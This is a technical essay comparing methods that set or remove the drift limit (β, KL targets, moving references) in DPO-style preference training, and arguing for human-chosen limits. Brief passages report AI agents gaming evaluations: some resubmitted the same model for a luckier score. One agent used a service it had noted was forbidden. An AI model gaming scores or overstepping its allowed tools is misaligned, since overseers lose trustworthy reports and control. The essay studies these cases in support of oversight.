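*SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fixes every β before training starts. Three language models judged the answers in each of about 60,000 pairs, rating from 0 to 1 how large the difference was and how confident they were that the label was right. The method multiplies the two ratings and converts the product into a β between 0.03 and 0.3. For example, a difference of 0.8 with a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.4 and a β of 0.138. To reduce the influence of any one prompt or judge, the method uses three versions of the prompt, takes the median for each judge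 and averages the judges' values of β.

The judges also recorded whether each pair differed mainly in safety, factual accuracy, style or something else, but this category does not affect β, so a safety pair and a style pair with the same ratings get the same β. A person chooses the range, the instructions to the judges and the formula.

These are the length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Random β per pair | SP²DPO, standard version | SP²DPO, best version | DPO, best of three β |
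|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.02 | 6.82 | 7.55 | 7.45 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.35 | 41.02 | 42.15 | 41.08 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | not reported | 31.23 | 32.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.02 | 34.19 | 34.19 | 34.80 |

The standard version beat random values of β on all three models with results, so the ratings carry some useful information. But it did slightly worse than tuned DPO each time. The best version won on two of four models, but He and colleagues picked it by its score on this same benchmark, which is also a form of tuning. The DPO baseline was not especially strong either, since it included no β below 0.1, and Liu and colleagues had found the best values for two 7B models at 0.01 and 0.02.

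### Why the rules disagree

β-DPO gives a higher β to pairs with large margins, while ε-DPO tends to give a higher β to pairs with small ones. Both report better scores than DPO with a fixed β. The researchers also describe β in opposite ways. Wu and colleagues call a high β cautious, whereas He and colleagues say that it enforces a preference more strongly.

Both descriptions can be right, depending on the margin. For a pair with margin m, the slope of the DPO loss has the size βσ(−βm). This is how hard the pair pushes the model:

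| Margin, in nats | Push with β = 0.1 | Push with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 7 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0007 |

The higher β pushes the model harder when the margin is below about 7 nats, and the lower β pushes harder above that. β-DPO's designers intended it to ease off on pairs that the model has already learned well, but it does so only once their margins are large enough. ε-DPO puts more weight on pairs that the model does not yet rank clearly. Lee and colleagues add that the model's margin is not always a good measure of the difference in quality between two answers, which makes β-DPO's signal less reliable.

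### Two loops at once

DualLoop-DPO combines a KL target with a signal from the batch. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, uses a slow loop that resembles the 2019 controller. It tracks a smoothed KL divergence and multiplies the baseline β by

exp(0.01 × (KL − target)/target)

The slow loop raises β by about 1 per cent per step if the divergence stays at twice the target, and makes no change while the divergence is within 10 per cent of the target. The fast loop multiplies the baseline by 1 + 4H, where H measures how uncertain the model is about the current batch. At H = 0.5 the fast loop triples β immediately, whereas the slow loop would need about 110 steps at twice the target. The runs lasted only 120 steps, so the fast loop probably had more influence on β.

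The user sets the KL target (0.04), the initial β and the strength of both loops. The slow loop raises β when the model drifts too far, yet Chai also writes that a high β causes drift. This is plausible while margins are small, and the slow loop could then increase the drift it is meant to reduce. Measuring KL with and without the slow loop would show whether this happens, but Chai reports only win rates for the ablations.

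Chai trained a 7B model on about 300 pairs with one random seed, and two language models judged the answers. DualLoop-DPO won 86 per cent of comparisons with fixed-β DPO and 87 per cent with the model before training. But in a preliminary test on 50 prompts, fixed-β DPO won about 88 per cent against the model before training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, DualLoop-DPO should then have won about 98 per cent against that model, so the win rates don't fit together well. Against β-DPO, DualLoop-DPO won 91 per cent of comparisons under one judge and 64 per cent under the other.

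### A reference model that moves

TR-DPO keeps β fixed and changes the reference model. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of update. A soft update moves the reference's weights a fraction α of the way towards the trained model after every step. A hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the trained model every τ steps. The practitioner chooses β and either α or τ, and the updates follow that fixed schedule whatever happens during training.

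One argument for replacing the reference model during training is that DPO's loss becomes almost flat once margins are large. If the preferred answers have become less probable by then, training has trouble restoring their probability. A new reference resets the margins to zero and makes the loss steep again.

Updating the reference model during training also removes the limit on total drift. In the earlier one-label run with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, the margin reached 4.4 nats after 100 steps and 46 nats after 10,000. If we update the reference every 100 steps, each block adds another 4.4 nats, so after 10,000 steps the margin relative to the original model is about 440 nats.

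When the reference is updated, disagreement among raters no longer stops the margin from growing. If 90 per cent of raters prefer answer A, DPO with a fixed reference settles at a margin of 22 nats. Once that model becomes the reference, the best margin grows by another 22 nats. IPO's target margin likewise grows from 5 nats to 50 after ten reference updates if the model reaches its target each time.

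On AlpacaEval 2, hard updates raised the score of a Llama-3-8B model from 18.2 per cent with DPO to 27.7. Soft updates raised it from 14.4 with IPO to 29.5. But the results depend on how often the reference is updated. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, a 2.8B model whose reference was updated every 512 steps won 47.4 per cent of comparisons with DPO and lost 42.0. With updates every 64 steps, it won only 30.4 per cent and lost 59.6.

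Models trained with TR-DPO moved further from the original model in KL divergence than those trained with ordinary DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that the TR-DPO models still gave better answers at the same divergence. On a 2B model, Lee and colleagues found that TR-DPO moved further from the original model than ε-DPO and did worse at equal divergence. So moving the reference can be better than keeping it fixed, but another way of relaxing the limit can give better results for the same divergence.

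### Losses without β

SimPER removes both β and the reference model. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, score each answer by its inverse perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. The loss is

inverse perplexity of the rejected answer − inverse perplexity of the preferred answer

If the model's average token probability, in this sense, is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the loss is −0.1. The loss cannot fall below −1.

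Unlike DPO's loss, SimPER's depends on how likely the preferred answer is, not only on the ratio of its probability to the rejected answer's. The two models in the earlier three-answer example had the same DPO loss, but SimPER's loss is −0.78 for the model that usually gives the preferred answer and −0.02 for the one that almost never does.

Although the loss has no hyperparameters, someone still has to choose a learning rate and a number of training steps. With no reference model in the loss, these choices are the main limits on drift. The loss also has no minimum at a finite distance, because it approaches −1 only as the probability of every token in the preferred answer approaches 1 and the probability of the rejected answer approaches 0. Xiao and colleagues report gains of up to 5.7 points over earlier methods on AlpacaEval 2.

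ξ-DPO keeps one setting but reads its value from the data. It builds on SimPO, a method without a reference model that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, and that needs both a scale β and a target margin γ. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, show how sensitive γ can be. On pairs of similar quality, lowering it from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3 to 49 per cent, while on pairs with one clearly worse answer it made almost no difference. AlphaDPO, another variant of SimPO, adjusts γ during training but brings back a reference model and adds a setting of its own.

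Let a⁺ and a⁻ be the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. ξ-DPO measures their relative gap,

(a⁺ − a⁻) / |a⁺ + a⁻|

which always lies between −1 and 1. With a⁺ = −1 and a⁻ = −1.5, the gap is 0.2. Multiplying both scores by the same β would not change it, so β drops out. The loss is the squared distance from a target gap ξ, with a much weaker pull on pairs that have already passed the target.

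To set ξ, the user computes the gap for every pair under the starting model and picks a high quantile. Fan and colleagues recommend the 90th to 95th percentile if a strong reward model built the dataset and its pairs are close in quality, and the 97th to 99.9th if a weaker reward model built it and the gaps are large. The user therefore still has to judge what kind of dataset it is and choose a percentile. Fan and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several preference benchmarks, and similar results across a reasonable range of ξ.

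The starting model influences ξ but does not appear in the loss afterwards. ξ gives the loss a finite target, which DPO does not have when labels are unanimous, but this target fixes only the ratio of the two scores. Scores of −1 and −1.5 have the same ratio as −10 and −15, although both answers are extremely unlikely in the second case. ξ can therefore limit the ratio without limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

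### What the methods leave to people, and what the tests measured

| What the method automates | Method | What a person still chooses | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a chosen limit | KL controller | KL target | Human preference |
| Reaching a chosen limit | Constraints on rewards | Required reward levels | Automatic or learned scores |
| Reaching a chosen limit, plus changes for uncertainty | DualLoop-DPO | KL target, initial β, strength of both loops | Win rates from AI judges |
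| Choosing the limit | β-DPO | Baseline β, strength of the adjustment, share of pairs kept | Win rates from GPT-4 |
| Choosing the limit | ε-DPO | Initial β and ε | Chat benchmarks |
| Choosing the limit | SP²DPO | Range of β, judges and their instructions | One chat benchmark |
| No explicit limit from the start | TR-DPO | β and the timetable of updates | Chat benchmarks and win rates |
| No explicit limit | SimPER | Learning rate and length of training | Chat and general benchmarks |
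| No explicit limit | ξ-DPO | Quantile, learning rate and length of training | Preference benchmarks |

The evidence for β-DPO, ε-DPO and SP²DPO consists of chat win rates. Lee and colleagues note that they did not design ε-DPO for safety, and He and colleagues say that their benchmark does not test safety. Neither the KL controller nor the method of Moskovitz and colleagues was tested for safety.

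Evidence about forgetting is limited. SimPER had the best average rank on ten benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. These benchmarks can reveal lost abilities, but a rank among fine-tuned models doesn't measure how much each one lost compared with its starting point. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested TR-DPO on MixEval, a collection of tasks beyond chat.

The safety tests measured resistance to jailbreaks and the harmlessness, among other qualities, of answers to 150 provocative prompts. The constrained method with a helpfulness floor raised a safety score, but that score came from a learned model, which training can exploit like any other proxy.

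Chai's study has the most direct comparison with the model before training. On questions that tempt a model to flatter or to accept false premises, the judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to the original model 77 per cent of the time. On safety prompts, they judged its answer safer than the original model's in only 30.5 per cent of comparisons. It beat DPO with a fixed β in 83 per cent of comparisons on those prompts, but every version of DPO lost to the original model. The training pairs came from a general instruction dataset, so a KL target measured on them would barely detect a change limited to dangerous requests.

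## What is lost when no person chooses the drift limit

DualLoop-DPO kept a KL target, yet its answers on safety prompts got worse, because nobody had set a limit for those prompts. A better controller would not have fixed this. The general argument for keeping a person involved has four steps:

1. A drift limit determines how far a model may follow the proxy away from the reference model, so choosing one means judging how far to trust the proxy.
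2. An automatic rule works only from training signals, such as gradients, margins, rewards and KL divergence.
3. Those signals do not reveal how wrong the proxy is.
4. An automatic rule therefore cannot make the judgement, although the number it produces may be a good one.

### Trust in the proxy

In RLHF, β determines how strongly a difference in reward overrides the reference model. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses 0.01 to train agents that operate computers and write software, while *Clearing the FoG* (2026) uses 0.03 to train agents that look up evidence in a knowledge graph. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, one earns 0.1 more reward, and training reaches the ideal optimum, the better-scoring answer becomes 28 times as likely as the other with β = 0.03 and 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.01. The lower value is sensible only if a reward difference of 0.1 nearly always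 means a better answer.

Developers sometimes choose β for reasons unrelated to how far they trust the reward. A higher β can keep training stable, so someone might settle on 0.03 because runs at 0.01 collapsed. But β has the same effect on the optimal model whatever the reason for choosing it, so a developer who sets it only for stability is also deciding how far to trust the reward, without having considered it.

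### What the training record leaves out

Suppose the proxy loss is |x − 10|, as before, with the reference model at x = 0, and the true loss is either |x − 4| or |x − 10|. The gradients and proxy losses are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those must stop at the same x. The two possible true losses at that x add up to at least 6, so one of them is at least 3. The safest choice is x = 7, but someone who knew which case applied could reach a true loss of zero. The impossibility proofs for unknown D and G have the same structure, but here exact gradients or a better-behaved proxy would not help, because the missing information is about the true loss.

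People sometimes have that information. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, knew that their labellers judged only style. A developer may also know that labellers had thirty seconds per pair or did not check facts.

A developer can give a rule some of this information too. If people prefer the better of two models' answers 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 100 independent comparisons picks the better model about 97 per cent of the time. That would be enough to choose between stopping at 4 and stopping at 10. Uncertainty estimates cost less but give less complete information. A developer can train several reward models on different samples of the preference pairs and limit drift where they disagree. This helps with answers for which data are scarce. But if the labellers consistently favoured long answers, all the reward models will give long answers higher scores, and their disagreement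 won't reveal the bias.

Ordinary training signals can also be more useful than the argument implies. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMZero*, let language-model agents run GRPO in stages and change the settings between them. On a chemistry task, the KL loss rose sixteenfold while the validation score stayed flat, and an agent responded by raising the KL penalty fivefold. The researchers suggest watching KL as an early warning, because the spike came one or two stages before the validation score got worse. When the agents could see only the reward, the average test score fell from 61.5 to 49.5 per cent.

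These results show that training signals can help a system set a better drift limit for a given task. But the validation scores covered the same tasks as the rewards, so they could reveal unstable training more easily than they could reveal that a reward measured the wrong thing. The third step of the argument holds for DoG, Prodigy and β-DPO, which use no outside evidence, but it fails for a system that uses fresh human ratings, to the extent that those ratings cover what people care about.

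### Copied defaults

A harder objection is that the argument compares automatic rules with an ideal person who considers each reward separately. Khaled and Jin note that GPT-3, BLOOM, LLaMA and Llama 2 all used Adam or AdamW with identical momentum settings. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which studies agents that work in a computer terminal, takes its training settings from an earlier paper, including a learning rate of 0.000001 and no KL penalty, although the data, prompts and rewards vary between its experiments. Copying settings is a reasonable way to save time, but people who do it aren't making a new judgement about each reward.

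Kasimbeg and colleagues describe tuning in deep learning as a mixture of "idiosyncratic human judgment" and partly automated search. They argue that this makes results harder to reproduce, and that there is no reason to expect typical researchers to be good at tuning. Search algorithms don't remove the problem, because someone still has to choose the search range.

In one of Fang and colleagues' tests, a fixed recipe that practitioners had tuned on other tasks scored 53.2 per cent on science questions, below the untrained model's 53.6. A grid search over learning rates and adapter ranks scored 53.0, while letting agents change the settings scored 58.5.

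The argument for having a person choose the limit therefore can't be that people find better values. One advantage of a copied default is that a reader can find it in a table and ask whether it suits the new reward, though this helps little if nobody asks.

### When AI agents run the training

AI agents that run post-training can read test results and choose almost any setting, so they aren't restricted to a fixed formula. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one processor. The best agent averaged 23.2 per cent across four base models and seven benchmarks, compared with 7.5 for the base models and 51.1 for their developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Newer agents have narrowed the gap with the developers' versions. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5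 per cent with Qwen3-4B, one of those four base models, compared with 44.8 for the official version.

Most of these runs had no β to choose, because the agents in PostTrainBench relied on supervised fine-tuning and tried DPO only once. The main limits on drift were therefore the learning rate, the number of steps and the deadline. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), which gives agents more structured training tools, DPO-style training was associated with an improvement in only 1 of 35 uses. So there is little evidence on how well agents choose drift limits for preference training.

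The agents in AutoTrainess also changed the starting point. They continued from the best checkpoint so far 322 times and went back to the base model only 133 times. As with TR-DPO's moving reference, a limit measured from the latest checkpoint does not bound the total movement.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, kept more control. They set ranges for the learning rate and adapter rank, and agents chose values within them over five rounds of training. The agents could see one set of benchmarks, and the researchers scored the models on another. The best agent's models gained 2.3 points on average, but in the round with the best visible scores, Qwen3-4B had gained 4.3 points in medicine and 6.9 in programming and lost 4.4 in mathematics. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what people will use the model for, but the benchmark weights all five subjects equally regardless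 of use.

The closest evidence on alignment itself comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They gave Claude agents one problem at a time, such as deception or compliance with jailbreaks, and let them propose methods for training small models. For power seeking, 95 per cent of the methods used preference optimization, mostly DPO. Across ten problems, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, and they improved scores on a hidden benchmark for every problem.

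In that study, people chose the benchmarks, capped each run at about 30 minutes and limited how much ability a model could lose. A method failed if the 95 per cent confidence interval for any of three capability scores fell entirely below the original model's interval. This rule limits drift in behaviour, but it can be loose. With 500 questions and scores near 50 per cent, each interval extends about 4.4 points either way, so a model could lose almost 9 points and still pass.

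The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven problems those researchers made proposals for. The agents had an advantage, because they could test about 150 methods per problem while the researchers could not revise their ideas. Still, the result is good evidence that people don't have to choose every training setting if they choose the tests well. Chen and colleagues warn that the methods may damage unmeasured abilities, and that the gains may not survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

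An earlier Anthropic experiment shows why such caution is warranted. Copies of Claude chose how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and they recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap between the two models, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. But The Decoder reports that the results then vanished in production.

Training may soon make agents better at running post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) creates practice tasks for this purpose. If the reward comes from benchmark scores, a model trained on these tasks will also learn to choose drift limits based on those scores.

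### What people lose

Someone who chooses a limit can explain and defend it. If a developer sets a KL target of 6 nats, a reviewer can ask why it isn't 3. Under ε-DPO, nobody chooses the final β. Fang and colleagues' agents changed the KL coefficient in 12 of the 13 transitions between stages of their best runs. The agents recorded a diagnosis for each change, and the researchers checked every observation against the logs and found it correct. So automation can leave reasons for people to inspect, but these reasons concerned stalled or unstable training, not whether the reward deserved more trust.

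Developers also lose some protection against lucky results if they don't fix the stopping point in advance. Suppose 16 checkpoints each have a true win rate of 50 per cent, and developers test each one with 500 comparisons. The highest measured rate will be about 54 per cent on average, by chance. Agents can exploit this chance variation. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a higher score.

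An automatic system can also fix its choices in advance. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write down its method and training configuration before it saw any results, and the system then froze the document. However, a developer who committed to a fixed training length and always kept the final model would usually have missed the round with the best visible scores, which was not the last round in seven of Wang and colleagues' nine setups.

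A person can also set a strict drift limit on dangerous requests and a loose one on writing style, but an automatic rule that uses only the average drift over all prompts cannot. Suppose a model complies with 1 per cent of dangerous requests. A limit of 0.01 nats, measured only on dangerous requests, allows that rate to rise to at most about 2.7 per cent. If such requests are rare, the same limit on the average over all prompts would allow the rise to 99 per cent described earlier.

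Chen and colleagues used separate limits when Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of ten alignment problems, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware of being tested. The best solution closed 65 per cent of the measured safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after full alignment training.

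Separate limits may sometimes be unnecessary. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), four models trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84 per cent of their safety gains. A developer would still need a safety test to find out whether a new model does the same.

Finally, a sweep over settings gives people several models to compare, and they may notice a problem that no metric covers, such as the repeated opening line in Raychev and colleagues' stories. A single automatic run offers no such comparison. Agents can run many experiments, but they usually produce far more models than people can examine. The written descriptions in Chen and colleagues' system help people understand each method, but they do not replace reading what the trained model writes.

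### What people gain

An optimizer that sets its own learning rate needs fewer trial runs, so its clearest benefit is lower cost. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's use of Claude and $150 an hour for a human researcher. Anthropic argues that safety research will need automation to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. But agents that search widely can use a lot of computing power. Fang and colleagues' system needed between 4,159 and 10,013 processor-hours per task, even though it stopped 62 per cent of its training runs early.

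A fixed rule should also give the same limit whenever the data, code and random seed are the same. This makes experiments easier to reproduce and removes one way to favour a preferred method through extra tuning. Agents are less predictable: when Wang and colleagues compared two runs of the same agent, only 24 per cent of the datasets used in either run were used in both.

The practitioners' recipe failed on science questions, which shows that an automatic method can also avoid some bad settings. A developer who has no time to tune and doesn't know the proxy's weaknesses may do better with a well-tested rule than with an arbitrary choice.

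### A radius chosen by a person

People can keep control of the drift limit without choosing the learning rate. A person fixes a radius R around the reference model's weights w₀, and a parameter-free method chooses its own steps inside it. If a step ends outside the radius, the optimizer moves the weights straight back to the nearest allowed point:

w ← w₀ + R(w − w₀)/‖w − w₀‖

Ivgi and colleagues analyse DoG with exactly this kind of correction, for any closed convex region. With a convex loss and bounded gradients, their result gives, with high probability and up to constants and logarithmic factors,

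f(w̄) − (lowest loss within the radius) ≤ R G/√T

where G is now the largest gradient inside the radius and w̄ is a weighted average of the positions. The average also lies within the radius, because a ball is convex. T-DoG's much shorter steps are unnecessary here, since the correction itself stops the weights from running away.

The radius also solves the problem of unanimous preference labels, because a continuous loss always has a minimum on a closed ball, even if it would keep falling forever without the radius. In the earlier model with the margin as its only weight and β = 0.1, a radius of 20 nats means the loss is lowest at a margin of 20, where it is 0.13.

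On the proxy |x − 10|, DoG with a radius of 5 stops at x = 5. If the true loss is |x − 4|, its loss there is 1, compared with 6 for the unrestricted run. If the proxy is correct, its loss is 5, compared with 0 for the unrestricted run. A radius of 7 gives a loss of 3 in both cases, which is the lowest worst-case loss possible without knowing which case applies. The result therefore depends on the radius a person chooses.

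The convex guarantee doesn't hold for a full neural network, but the limit on movement does, because the correction doesn't depend on convexity. The theorem covers DoG but not Prodigy or other methods based on Adam, which most people use for language models.

The larger gap is between how far the weights move and how much the model's behaviour changes. Under the approximation KL ≈ ½δᵀFδ, a radius R guarantees a KL limit only if it is small enough for the most sensitive direction. To keep the divergence below 0.1 nats where the curvature is 100, R must be at most 0.045. In a direction of curvature 0.01, the model could move a hundred times as far before reaching 0.1 nats. A radius that is safe in every direction therefore blocks a lot of harmless change, but raising it to permit that change may allow harmful drift in more sensitive directions.

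For log-linear policies, a person could set the limit in nats instead. The negative log-probability of an answer is convex in the weights, so KL(π₀ ‖ π), the KL divergence averaged over the reference model's own answers, is convex too. The weights that keep it below a chosen value therefore form a convex region. Adding a loose radius keeps the region bounded, so DoG's guarantee applies. This version of KL divergence also best predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' small experiment. In a neural network, the region is generally not convex, and finding the nearest point inside it could take a great deal of computation.

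A practical compromise is to train within a radius and then measure KL divergence and behaviour on prompts that people chose beforehand. The radius could come from earlier, similarly trained models that passed the same tests. The training code should enforce the radius, because an instruction to an agent may not be enough. One of Rank and colleagues' agents noted that it must not use a particular service to generate training data, then did so hours later, probably because the instruction had dropped out of its working context.

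If the trained model exceeds a KL limit, the developer can shrink all the weight changes by the same factor without further training. Halving small changes reduces the KL divergence to about a quarter. The shrunken model may not be the best one within the limit, so a developer who has the compute for another run would train again with that limit.
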